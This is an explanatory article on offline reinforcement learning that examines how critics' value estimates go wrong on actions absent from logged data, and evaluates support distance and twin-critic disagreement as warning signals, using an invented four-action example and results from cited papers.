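# Support distance and twin-critic disagreement as uncertainty signals for offline reinforcement learning policies

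## Learning a policy from logged data, and why its value estimates go wrong

Offline reinforcement learning, called batch reinforcement learning in older papers, is a form of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past decisions and their results. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error, acting, observing what follows and adjusting. The offline version needs no trials, which is most clearly an advantage where trials are dangerous. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medical treatment. No clinician would let a half-trained program experiment on patients, but hospitals already have histories of treatments that physicians chose.

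A policy that only copies the logged data can hardly improve on it, but a policy that chooses other actions needs value estimates for actions whose results were never recorded. These estimates can be badly wrong, so practitioners look for warning signs that are easy to compute. Two common ones are support distance, which is how far an action is from the data, and twin-critic disagreement, which is how much two value estimates for the same action differ. How useful each sign is depends on how the estimates go wrong.

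### States, actions and the log

At each step the learning program, or agent, observes a state s, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or the joint angles of a robot. It takes an action a, receives a number r called the reward, and moves to the next state s′. The usual model is the Markov decision process, which assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, typically a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

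The log is a fixed set of transitions (s, a, r, s′). The behaviour policy is the policy that chose the logged actions. It may be a mixture (several physicians, or an old controller with occasional human overrides), and the learner usually does not know it. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the offline setting from the older "off-policy" one, in which an agent also learns from past experience but keeps collecting more.

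The support of the behaviour policy is the set of state-action pairs it produces with non-zero probability. The log is a finite sample from that set, so a pair missing from the log may be one the behaviour policy never produces, or one it could have produced but did not. If the behaviour policy picks actions uniformly at random, every action is in the support, and Levine and colleagues note that even standard algorithms can then do very well offline.

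To compare actions, most methods train a critic, or Q-function. Q(s, a) estimates the discounted future reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The log does not contain this quantity. It contains one reward and one next state for each action, so training has to construct a target for the critic, known as the Bellman target:

y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

Training then moves Q(s, a) towards y. The target y includes the critic's own estimate, in practice computed by a slowly updated copy of the network. Using one estimate to train another is called bootstrapping. In Q-learning, π(s′) is the action with the highest estimate at s′. Finding that action exactly is usually impractical when actions are continuous, so actor-critic methods train a second network, the actor, to produce actions to which the critic gives high values.

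### How extrapolation error arises

In the Bellman target, r and s′ come from the log, but the policy being trained chooses the action π(s′), and the log may contain nothing similar. The critic is a neural network, so it still outputs a value for this state-action pair. It extrapolates that value from the pairs it was trained on, and no term in the training loss corrects it if it is wrong. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

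An extrapolated value may be too low as easily as too high. If it is too low, the policy passes over an action that may have been good, but the error does not compound. If it is too high, the policy moves towards that action, because training favours the actions with the highest estimates. Suppose two actions are each worth 5 and the critic's errors on them are +2 and −2. The errors average to zero, but the maximum of the two estimates is 7. Taking the maximum therefore turns unbiased noise into overestimation. *SMAC*, a 2026 paper on moving from offline to online training, describes a loop in which an inflated prediction raises the target, the critic learns too high a value from that target, and the policy can then move further towards the bad action.

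The error also travels. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write the process as an inequality. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the distance between the critic's estimate at iteration k and the optimal value, and let δₖ(s, a) be the fresh error that the critic makes in fitting its current target. Then

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

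where E averages over the possible next states. Errors at the next step, discounted by γ, add to the fresh errors at this one. The fresh errors are likely to be large precisely where the log has no data, since training never reduces them there directly.

An overestimate at one state-action pair can spread to pairs many steps earlier. If γ = 0.99, the path is deterministic and the critic fits its targets exactly, an overestimate of 10 at (s′, π(s′)) adds 9.9 to the value of the pair before it, about 9.8 to the one before that, and 3.7 to the pair a hundred steps back. All of those earlier pairs may be well covered by the log, so a pair can lie close to the data and still have a wrong value because of an error at a later step. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this in a small gridworld where the behaviour policy heads for the wrong corner with a little random exploration. Standard updates carried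 large errors from rarely visited squares into well-visited ones. Restricting the updates to the behaviour policy's own actions reduced the spread, but tied the learner to a policy that was heading the wrong way.

Fujimoto and colleagues list two sources of error besides missing actions. When outcomes are random, a few logged transitions misrepresent what usually follows an action, so the target is inaccurate even for a state-action pair in the log. And because training weights each pair by how often it occurs in the log, the critic may fit common pairs well but be inaccurate on the rarer pairs that the new policy prefers. Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that in a finite problem with deterministic outcomes, a policy whose state-action pairs all lie within the log has no extrapolation error. This guarantee does not hold with neural networks and continuous actions.

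More data, a common remedy for overfitting, does not always fix these errors. Kumar and colleagues trained a standard actor-critic algorithm on logs from an expert policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Actual returns were negative while the critic's values grew enormous, and larger logs did not close the gap. By contrast, Levine and colleagues cite a system that used a form of Q-learning to learn effective robotic grasping from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further online practice improved it considerably. The variety of logged actions seems to matter at least as much as their number.

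### Why new experience corrects the error and a log cannot

An online agent that overestimates an action's value will try the action, get a lower reward than it predicted, and lower its estimate after training on the new transition. Overestimation may even be useful online, because it leads the agent to explore parts of the environment it knows little about. An offline agent can't collect that new transition, so the log contains nothing to contradict the overestimate, and further training repeats it. In the recent textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) describes this difference in terms of safety, writing that online learning can be unsafe because it explores, and offline learning can be unsafe because it cannot verify its extrapolations.

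Fujimoto and colleagues isolated the effect with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained an actor-critic agent on three logs without letting it act: the complete, deliberately noisy history of another agent's training, the stream of data from an agent learning at the same time, and a million transitions from an expert. In all three cases, it performed much worse than the agent that had produced the data. The second case is the strongest evidence because both agents used the same algorithm and data, yet their performance differed widely in every trial. With the expert's log, the offline agent soon began choosing actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged.

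Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the second case into a general method. An "active" agent plays and learns, while a "passive" twin with different starting weights trains on the same batches in the same order. Across 57 Atari games, the passive twin generally failed to learn properly. The two networks tended to give similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions were less correlated. After 100 million steps, their highest-valued actions differed in more than 75% of states on average.

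Kumar and colleagues treat bootstrapping as central to the error. When Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive twin the active agent's own training targets, its overestimation disappeared, but most of the performance gap remained. The gap survived even when they removed bootstrapping and trained the network directly on observed returns. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the error, but that the cause is a flexible network extrapolating from data that cover too few actions. Their agents chose among a handful of discrete moves, so the relative importance of the two may differ in continuous control, where a policy can search the whole action space for a spuriously high value. The passive network strongly overestimated some values in only about 12 of the 57 games. A monitor that watched for exploding values would probably have missed much of the failure, since a policy can fail just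 by ranking the wrong action first.

In the same experiments, replacing 10–20% of the passive twin's training data with transitions it had generated itself narrowed the gap substantially, and an equal mix of the two kinds of data closed it. An offline learner can't use this remedy because it has no transitions of its own.

During training, the critic and the policy see only states from the log, so only the actions can be unfamiliar. After deployment, the policy's own choices can also lead it into unfamiliar states. Levine and colleagues reproduce a bound for a policy trained to copy optimal actions with error rate ε. Over an episode of H steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to H²ε, because one mistake may lead to a state where more are likely. If the learner can collect correct labels for the states it reaches, the growth is proportional to Hε.

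### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A critic's estimate can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more relevant data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcomes, and remains no matter how much data is collected. If ten thousand patients have received a drug and half of them recovered, the recovery rate is well known, but whether the next patient will recover is still uncertain because of aleatoric uncertainty. For a dose that no patient has received, the recovery rate itself is unknown, so there is epistemic uncertainty too.

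Extrapolation error reflects epistemic uncertainty. The critic estimates an average return, so a wide spread of outcomes around a well-measured average is not an error. But random outcomes do make the estimate epistemically uncertain when there are few observations, which is the second of Fujimoto and colleagues' three causes. If the returns from an action have a standard deviation of 10, the average of four independent observations has a standard error of 5, and the average of four hundred has a standard error of 0.5.

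Uncertainty signals are meant to flag unreliable value estimates, assuming that epistemic uncertainty is higher for actions outside the data. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to the next action in the Bellman target and proposes sampling actions with lower uncertainty there. However, *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that neural networks are known to make overconfident predictions on unfamiliar state-action pairs. It also describes earlier work in which mild, controlled extrapolation beyond the logged data improved learning, so a signal that penalized every action outside the data would rule out good actions along with bad ones. Any practical signal is a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, and its usefulness has to be tested empirically.

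### Two measures of a signal, and an invented example

Spearman correlation measures how closely two quantities, such as a warning signal and the true size of the critic's error, agree in how they rank the same items. It runs from −1 for exactly opposite orders to +1 for identical ones, and is near 0 when neither quantity tends to rise or fall with the other.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies when each case is either a failure or not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher signal score than a randomly chosen non-failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

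This invented example has one state, and an action is any number from 0 to 1. The log holds six actions, at 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.70. The policy can choose among four candidate actions, and two critics have been trained on the same log from different random initializations. The table also gives the true values, which would be unknown with a real log.

| Candidate | Action | True value | Critic 1 | Critic 2 |
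|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| B | 0.50 | 3 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| C | 0.95 | 2 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| D | 0.70 | 5 | 5.5 | 9.0 |

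## Support distance: how far an action lies from the data

The log in the invented example contains five actions between 0.10 and 0.30 and one at 0.70. Support distance measures how far each of the four candidates lies from these six actions. The name is slightly misleading because the distance is measured to the logged sample rather than to the support itself.

### Support, density and distance

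An action is either in the support or outside it, while its density varies with how often the behaviour policy chooses actions near it. Suppose the behaviour policy draws uniformly from 0.10 to 0.30 five times in six, and uniformly from 0.60 to 0.80 the rest of the time. Candidate A (0.22) is in the support even though it does not appear in the log. D (0.70) is also in the support, but its density is a fifth of A's. B (0.50) and C (0.95) are outside the support.

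A policy that draws uniformly from 0 to 1 could also have produced these six actions, though less probably. Under that policy all four candidates are in the support and have equal density, but their distances to the log are unchanged. A large distance therefore shows that the log contains no similar action, but not whether the behaviour policy would ever choose it. A small distance doesn't prove support either. Under the two-part policy, an action of 0.31 has zero probability, yet it lies only 0.01 from a logged action. Distance may be the more relevant quantity for a critic, because the critic trains on the log and has no access to the policy that produced it.

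When states are continuous, exactly the same state hardly ever occurs twice, so the log usually contains only one action for each state. Judging any other action requires data from similar states. Support distance is therefore usually measured in a joint space, where each state-action pair is one point.

### Computing the distance

Let (sᵢ, aᵢ) be a logged pair, and let the index j run over the coordinates of the state and m over those of the action. The scaled distance from a new pair (s, a) to this logged pair is

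dᵢ(s, a) = √( β² Σⱼ ((sⱼ − sᵢⱼ)/σⱼ)² + Σₘ ((aₘ − aᵢₘ)/τₘ)² )

where σⱼ and τₘ are the standard deviations of the coordinates in the log and β is a weight on the state. The support distance is the average of dᵢ over the k logged pairs for which it is smallest.

Scaling is necessary because the coordinates come in different units. A change of 2 is trivial for a heart rate in beats per minute but serious for blood lactate in millimoles per litre. However, dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small changes in a variable that barely moves. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built simulated sepsis patients from intensive-care records and standardized each state variable using the patient's own record. They note that bilirubin, a measure of liver function, is nearly constant within many stays. Its standard deviation is then tiny, so a clinically meaningless change could count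 as a long distance.

The weight β sets how much a difference in state counts relative to a difference in action. For example, a policy might propose an action of 0.8 in a one-dimensional state of 0.5, with both coordinates already scaled. One logged pair has the same state and an action of 0.2; another has a state of 0.9 and the same action. With β = 1, the distances are 0.6 and 0.4, so the pair with the matching action is nearer. Raising β to 2 changes the distances to 0.6 and 0.8, so the pair with the matching state becomes nearer. Ran, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that only records from the same state matter as β grows, while any action that occurs anywhere in the log looks safe in every state as β approaches 0.

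The four-action example has one state and one action coordinate, so it needs neither a weight nor scaling.

| Candidate | Action | Three nearest logged actions | Distance, k = 1 | Mean distance, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30, 0.70, 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.70, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.70, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

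The choice of k matters most for D. At k = 1 its distance is zero, because the log contains that action, and D looks even safer than A. At k = 3 the average also includes the gaps of 0.40 and 0.45 to the main cluster, and D looks more remote than B, which nobody ever tried. The single record shows that the action is possible and what followed it once, though it may be a data-entry mistake or a lucky outcome, and a critic that fits it closely will predict the same outcome again. A larger k protects against this, but it also marks as remote any real cluster with fewer than k records, such as the practice of one unusually skilled physician.

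With larger k, the measure also better approximates density. In one dimension, if r is the distance to the kth neighbour among n logged actions, the density near an action is roughly k/(2rn). With k = 3, that gives about 3.6 at A and 0.56 at D. The estimate is less reliable when the records are not independent. Consecutive steps of one episode are often nearly identical, so three close neighbours may amount to a single piece of evidence. Requiring the neighbours to come from different episodes would be a simple remedy.

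Distances have no natural unit, so deciding what counts as far requires a reference. The obvious one is the distance from each logged pair to its nearest neighbour, excluding itself. In the example, this distance is 0.05 for each of the five clustered actions and 0.40 for the isolated one, so B's distance of 0.20 is four times the typical spacing. Wang and colleagues also avoid self-matches, on a larger scale, by splitting each log into a reference set and a held-out set and measuring how far the held-out pairs lie from the reference set.

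### What a distance can bound

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its value never changes by more than L per unit of distance. If both the true value function Q and the critic's estimate Q̂ have this property, a distance to the log limits the critic's error. Let x be the new pair, xᵢ a logged pair at distance dᵢ, L the constant of Q and L′ that of Q̂. The error at x splits into three parts:

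|Q̂(x) − Q(x)| ≤ |Q̂(x) − Q̂(xᵢ)| + |Q̂(xᵢ) − Q(xᵢ)| + |Q(xᵢ) − Q(x)|

The Lipschitz property limits the outer two to L′dᵢ and Ldᵢ. What remains is the critic's error at the logged pair, eᵢ, so

|Q̂(x) − Q(x)| ≤ eᵢ + (L + L′)dᵢ

The inequality holds for every logged pair, so it also holds for averages over k neighbours, with the mean error in place of eᵢ and the support distance in place of dᵢ. The constants must be defined for the same scaled and weighted distance.

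The invented example includes the true values, so we can check the bound against the actual errors. Between D and C, the true value falls from 5 to 2 over a distance of 0.25, so L is at least 12. Critic 1 rises from 5.5 to 9.0 over the same distance, so L′ is at least 14. With these minimum values and critic 1's error of 0.5 at D, the bound at C is 0.5 + 26 × 0.25 = 7, which equals the actual error. At B, which is 0.20 from D, the bound is 5.7 and the actual error is 3. For critic 2, L′ is at least 16 and the error at D is 4, so the bound at C is 11, while the actual error is 3.

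The bound matches the error only in the first case, because the critic's steepest rise there coincides with the true value's steepest fall. Usually the two functions move partly together and the errors cancel. The bound's single constant must also be large enough for the steepest point in the space, which makes the bound loose everywhere else.

L can't be calculated from a real log because the true values are unknown. A finite L may not even exist, since the true return can jump, as when a robot's foot clears a step at one joint angle and catches the edge at a slightly smaller one. Multiplying together bounds on how much each layer of the critic network can stretch its input gives a valid L′, but usually one far too large to be useful. The term eᵢ is also unknown, and bootstrapping can make it large even in the middle of the data. A distance of zero does not reduce eᵢ, as critic 2's error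 of 4 at the logged action D illustrates.

In practice, the bound at most supports using distance to rank actions by their likely error. Larger distances would tend to go with larger errors if the critic were about equally accurate at all logged pairs and both functions were about equally steep everywhere. If steepness varies between regions, an action near the data in a steep region can have a worse estimate than a distant action in a flat one.

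### Constraining a policy to its nearest logged pair

Ran and colleagues turned the distance with k = 1 into a training constraint, which they call PRDC. At each update, the actor proposes an action for every state in a batch, and a search finds the logged state-action pair nearest to each proposal. The actor's loss combines the distance to that pair with the critic's value for the proposed action, so minimizing it pulls the action towards the neighbour's action and towards higher estimated value. The neighbour may come from a different state, so the policy can adopt an action that does not appear in the log for the current state. TD3+BC, a simpler method that PRDC extends, instead pulls each action towards the one recorded in that same state.

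A toy environment called lineworld shows the difference. An agent moves left or right along a line of 102 cells, by up to one cell per step, and gets a reward only on reaching the right-hand end. In the hardest of four logs, even-numbered positions contain only moves to the left, and odd-numbered positions contain 99 moves to the left for each move to the right. PRDC learned to go right everywhere. TD3+BC copied the majority and went left, and it also failed on an easier log that contained only the odd positions. A third method, BEAR, failed as soon as left and right were equally common, because it averaged them and hardly moved. However, lineworld suits PRDC because the best action is the same in every state, so borrowing it from the next cell does no harm. In a maze, a good turn at one junction may be a bad one at the next, so the same borrowing would mislead the agent.

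On D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots, PRDC had the best average score in 13 of 18 tasks. On medium-quality Hopper data it scored 100.3, where 100 corresponds to an expert, and TD3+BC scored 59.3. These scores compare whole algorithms, and Ran and colleagues took the rival scores from earlier papers while tuning PRDC's settings for each task. Their test of β, the weight on the state in PRDC's search, is more informative about distance itself. On the medium Hopper data, PRDC did well with β at 1, 2 or 5 and badly at 0.1, where the search nearly ignores the state. It also did worse at 1000, where PRDC turns into copying. On logs of random behaviour, weights of 2 or less worked better than weights of 5 or more, since there is little point in copying random actions. For the three sizes of maze in a navigation task, they used 2, 7.5 and 15. The right weight therefore depends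 on the log, and a user without a simulator has no easy way to find it.

They also tried k = 2 and k = 4, pulling the policy towards the neighbours' average action. This brought almost no gains and made training less stable. The result provides little evidence about averaging distances, because that doesn't create a new action. Averaging two sensible actions can produce one that nobody would take. For example, if some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the average action may be to steer straight at it.

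The theory behind PRDC uses Lipschitz constants too, but its central inequality compares one function at two actions. If ε is the largest distance from the policy's choices to the log over all states, and the behaviour policy's action changes by at most M per unit of state, then

|Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, μ(s))| ≤ ((M + 2)/β + 1)Lε

where μ(s) is the behaviour policy's action. With M = 1, β = 2, L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the two values differ by at most 2.5. To get from there to an accurate critic, Ran and colleagues need the critic to be nearly right at μ(s), which they take from earlier work. They justify the smoothness of Q by the use of neural networks, which covers the learned function but not the true one. Their proof also treats the behaviour policy as having one action per state, and most of lineworld's own logs break that assumption by containing both left and right. Finally, training lowers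 the average distance over logged states, while the theorem requires a limit on the worst case over all states.

Ran and colleagues found that policies tended to earn higher returns when the state-action pairs they visited were closer to the log. They trained four other algorithms on the medium Hopper data for 3,000 steps, tested the policies every 100 steps, and recorded the mean distance of the visited pairs from the log. They speculate that a small distance goes with an accurate critic. But a barely trained policy falls over, which puts it in unusual states and earns it little reward however accurate the critic is. Training time alone could therefore produce much of this pattern.

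Support distance needs cautious interpretation because the distance measured on the deployed policy can differ a good deal from the distance that mattered in training the critic. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) trained a chain of four actors, anchoring the first to the logged actions and each later one to its predecessor. The first actor supplies the actions for the critic's training targets, and they deploy the fourth. Compared with TD3+BC, the first actor stayed closer to the logged actions while the fourth moved farther from them. Over a middle range of regularization strengths, the chain nevertheless averaged 79.9 on nine D4RL tasks, against 41.9 for TD3+BC. Choi and colleagues warn that the distances do not establish that either critic is more accurate.

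### Distances to a centre

Searching a log for neighbours takes time, so two faster variants replace the search with a summary of the data. *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (2022) introduces DOGE, which trains a network to output a distance for any state and action. The ideal output is a combination of the distances to all the training data, with non-negative weights. In the one-state example with equal weights, this is the mean distance to all six logged actions, or support distance with k = 6. The mean is 0.13 for A, 0.28 for B, 0.67 for C and 0.42 for D.

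The paper proves that the output is an upper bound on the distance to the centre of the data for that state. This holds because an average of distances is never smaller than the distance to the average. The centre here is 0.283, and the four candidates lie 0.06, 0.22, 0.67 and 0.42 from it. A limit on the learned distance therefore keeps actions near the middle of the logged actions. This is sensible when the logged actions form one cluster, but if they form two, the empty middle looks safest. In the example, B already looks safer than the logged action D. Ran and colleagues object that DOGE remains tied to the behaviour policy's distribution for this reason. In the scores they list, PRDC is clearly ahead on medium HalfCheetah data (63.5 to 45.3) and barely ahead on medium Hopper data (100.3 to 98.6), while DOGE is slightly ahead for a simulated walker (86.8 to 85.2).

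Wang and colleagues use an even simpler summary in the sepsis benchmark. They start from conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the critic's values for actions that the log does not support, and add what they call a guard. The guard computes the mean of all logged state-action pairs and the distance from that mean to the farthest logged pair. It flags any pair more than half that distance from the mean, and training then penalizes the values of flagged pairs. In practice, a steep but smooth curve replaces the sharp cut-off. An earlier version of the method used a density estimate, and Wang and colleagues present the distance from the mean as a substitute that needs little computation.

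In the four-action example, the limit is half of 0.417, or 0.208, so the guard passes A and flags B, C and D. It always flags the logged pair farthest from the centre, because that pair sets the radius and the limit is half the radius. If the isolated action were 1.00 instead of 0.70, the centre would move to 0.333, the limit would rise to 0.333, and the guard would pass B. One extreme record can therefore make the guard pass an action that is no better covered than before.

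The rule also becomes stricter as the number of dimensions grows, because points in many dimensions rarely lie near their common centre. The sepsis task has six state variables and three treatments, and each patient's log has about 100 transitions. If those nine coordinates were independent and normally distributed with equal spread, about four in five logged pairs would lie farther from the centre than half the largest radius. Real physiological data are neither independent nor normal, so the actual share may be quite different. A guard like this should therefore be tested on its own log to see how much of it is flagged.

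Wang and colleagues compared the guarded method with plain CQL and with DQN, a form of Q-learning with no protection against unfamiliar actions. They trained each method on the patient's own simulated log, a log from a cluster of similar patients, or a log from the whole population. The table gives the mean organ-failure score for ten test patients after 96 simulated hours. Lower scores are better.

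| Method | Patient's own log | Cluster log | Population log |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 7.81 | 7.74 | 9.34 |
| CQL | 6.55 | 7.57 | 6.98 |
| Guarded CQL | 5.82 | 7.00 | 7.06 |

The policy that generated the individual logs scored 5.16. The guard appears to help when the log comes from one patient, but its advantage over CQL disappears with the population log. This may be because pooling a hundred patients produces a centre that is typical of none of them. With ten patients and a spread of about one point in most cells, half-point differences are weak evidence either way.

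To explain the results, Wang and colleagues used the nearest-neighbour distance (k = 1) on normalized states and actions. Among the policies trained on individual logs, DQN visited state-action pairs farthest from the log on average, with a long tail of very distant ones. CQL stayed closer, and the guarded version stayed closest. They argue that the guarded method avoided unreliable extrapolation by staying near the data. The order is consistent with that explanation, but it covers only three methods, and the experiment did not measure the critics' errors on individual pairs. The simulators are also models fitted to recorded treatments, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with the records does not validate them for every combination a learned policy may visit. At large distances, both the critic and the simulator used to evaluate it are extrapolating.

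### Where distance becomes hard to interpret

Irrelevant coordinates can mask differences in relevant ones. Suppose two actions differ by three standard deviations in a single coordinate that matters, which adds 9 to the squared distance. If the state also includes 100 unrelated measurements, each independent and normally distributed, these add 200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 28 across pairs of records. Chance then largely determines which record is nearest. Setting β to 0.1 divides the state's contribution by 100, so the action affects the ranking again, but this also shrinks the contribution of relevant state variables. Neither PRDC nor the sepsis benchmark tests this case. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the sepsis states compact by choosing variables for their clinical relevance.

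The problem is especially severe when states are images. Moving a camera slightly changes thousands of pixel values, while the appearance of a small obstacle changes only a few. Ran and colleagues expect an image state to dominate the distance, which would reduce PRDC to copying the recorded action. They suggest measuring distance in a learned low-dimensional representation instead, but did not test this.

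Discrete actions have no obvious distance between them because their numeric labels are arbitrary. The usual solution gives each action its own coordinate, equal to 1 for that action and 0 for the others, so that any two different actions are √2 apart. Within a single state, the distance at k = 1 then shows only whether the action occurs in the log, and at larger k it gives a crude count of how often. Across states, it is better to search only among records of the same action and measure how similar their states are. Some discrete actions, such as dose levels, have an order. For a second benchmark on low blood pressure, Wang and colleagues converted recorded categories of fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) into continuous quantities. Distances between these quantities are meaningful if the spacing between the numbers reflects real differences in dose.

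In an unfamiliar state, every action is far from the data. If the nearest logged state is 3 units away and β = 1, an action that matches the one logged there has a distance of 3, and an action that differs from it by one unit has a distance of only √10, about 3.16. The distance correctly marks the situation as unfamiliar but hardly helps to choose among the actions. Reporting the distance to the nearest state separately would show an operator whether the state or the action is unusual. This problem is easy to overlook in development because training uses only logged states, where the state part of the distance can always be zero.

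No distance metric can supply outcomes that are missing from the data. In *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022) built a simulator from the nearest neighbours in a log to tune the settings of an agent that would keep learning after deployment. They observe that if nobody has taken an action in a similar state, the simulator needs an assumed outcome. Offline methods commonly assume a bad one. Zhao and colleagues also consider it reasonable to assume a good one if the agent can still gather data, because this encourages exploration. A large distance can therefore justify either avoiding an action or trying it, depending on whether anyone can correct a mistake.

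### The cost of searching

Comparing one pair with every record in a log of a million transitions takes a million distance calculations. That is fast enough for a monitor that checks one decision every few minutes, but too slow for training with PRDC, where a million steps with batches of 256 and an actor update every second step require 128 million searches. Ran and colleagues store the log in a k-d tree, which repeatedly splits the data in two along one coordinate so that a search can skip most branches. The average search time then grows with the logarithm of the log's size, and log₂ of a million is about 20. On the medium Hopper data, training took less time than with CQL, which does no searching.

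A k-d tree loses much of this advantage in high dimensions, because a search can rule out few branches when all records are about equally far away. The tree also fixes the scaling and the weight β in advance, so changing either means building a new one. For large logs and image data, Ran and colleagues mention approximate search, which may return a close record rather than the closest. If the program computes the distance to that record exactly, the result can be too large but not too small. Searching only a random part of the log has the same bias, so both methods can raise false alarms but can't make a remote action look close.

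Once trained, DOGE's distance function takes one pass through a network, however large the dataset, with no search through the data. But that network was trained on the same states as the critic, so its output in an unfamiliar state is also an extrapolation.

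## Twin-critic disagreement: how far two value estimates differ

Many actor-critic programs already train two critics, so comparing them costs almost nothing. Twin-critic disagreement, or the gap for short, is the absolute difference between their values for one state-action pair:

u(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₂(s, a)|

Twin-critic disagreement can be computed without searching the log or choosing a distance metric. The hope is that two networks trained from different random starts will agree where the data determine the value and differ where the networks extrapolate. However, the second critic was originally introduced for a different purpose, and the way it is trained limits what we can learn from the disagreement.

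### A remedy for overestimation

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) aimed to reduce overestimation in online learning. It tested DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm with one critic, by comparing its average value estimate over 10,000 states with the returns its policy earned over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were clearly too high on two simulated robots.

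An older method, double Q-learning, trains two estimates and uses each to value the actions that the other prefers. If their errors are independent, an action that one estimate overrates by chance gets an unbiased value from the other. This reduced the overestimation but did not remove it, because the two critics learned from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates. In some states the second critic's value was even higher than the first's, which was usually too high already. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore used the lower of the two values:

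y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

Here a′ is the policy's action at s′ plus a little random noise, and both critics train towards the same target y. This rule, clipped double Q-learning, can make values too low. The paper that introduced the rule considers this a lesser problem than overestimation, because underestimates do not compound. The full algorithm, TD3, also updates the actor less often than the critics. TD3+BC extends TD3 to offline data, and the thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also builds on it.

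Uncertainty comes up in the TD3 paper only as a "secondary benefit" of taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates. The expected minimum of several noisy estimates falls as the noise grows, so this rule favours states whose value estimates are less noisy.

### The minimum already contains a penalty

The lower of two numbers equals their mean minus half their difference:

min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2

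An algorithm that trains on the minimum of the two critics' values already subtracts half the gap between them from their mean. Half the gap is also the standard deviation of the two values when the variance is computed by dividing by two rather than one. Adding a separate disagreement penalty therefore only increases a penalty that the algorithm already applies.

*Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures* (Soffair and Katz, 2026) adds a disagreement penalty by subtracting α standard deviations of the critics' estimates from their minimum. With two critics and α = 0.2, the target is the mean minus 0.6 of the gap between the estimates, compared with 0.5 for the minimum alone. On six online robot-control tasks, this setting raised returns by 18.5% on average over plain TD3, though the averages use the best score from each run.

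In the four-action example, the gaps and the resulting values are as follows.

| Candidate | True value | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Gap | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 5.10 | 5.0 |
| B | 3 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 0.1 | 6.05 | 6.0 |
| C | 2 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 7.00 | 5.0 |
| D | 5 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 7.25 | 5.5 |

Maximizing the minimum selects B, which is worth only 3, while A and D are worth 5. The penalty works at C, where critic 1 is 7 too high. It fails at B because both critics are about 3 too high, which gives B the smallest gap of the four. A heavier penalty would not help, because B has a higher mean and a smaller gap than A, and subtracting any multiple of the gap leaves B ahead. With a weight below about 0.35 the policy chooses D, and with any larger weight it chooses B.

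TD3 itself would do worse here because it uses the minimum only in the critics' targets. It trains the actor to maximize critic 1's estimate alone, and that estimate is highest for C.

If a policy can choose any action between 0 and 1, training it on the minimum of the two critics can also draw it towards an action where they happen to agree. Critic 2 is 3.5 higher than critic 1 at D (0.70), and critic 1 is 4 higher than critic 2 at C (0.95). If both functions are continuous, they must cross somewhere in between, where the gap is zero. If they are straight lines between these points, they cross at about 0.82, where both give 7.1. That is the highest minimum between C and D, and it is also higher than B's 6.0. If the true value also follows a straight line between C and D, it is 3.6 at the crossing.

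### Two critics are a very small sample

Suppose the two value estimates for an action are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the uncertainty we want to know. Their difference is then normal with standard deviation √2·σ. The average gap, or absolute difference, is 2σ/√π, about 1.13σ, so the gap tracks σ on average. But the gap's standard deviation is about 0.85σ, or 76% of that average. About 6% of gaps are smaller than 0.1σ, and about 16% are larger than 2σ.

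This matters when the gap is used to rank actions. If one action has twice the σ of another, the more uncertain action still has the smaller gap about 30% of the time. If every failure had σ = 2 and every non-failure had σ = 1, the gap would have an AUROC of only 0.70, even though σ itself would separate them perfectly. Using the standard deviation of ten independent critics instead of the gap would give the wrong order in under 3% of comparisons.

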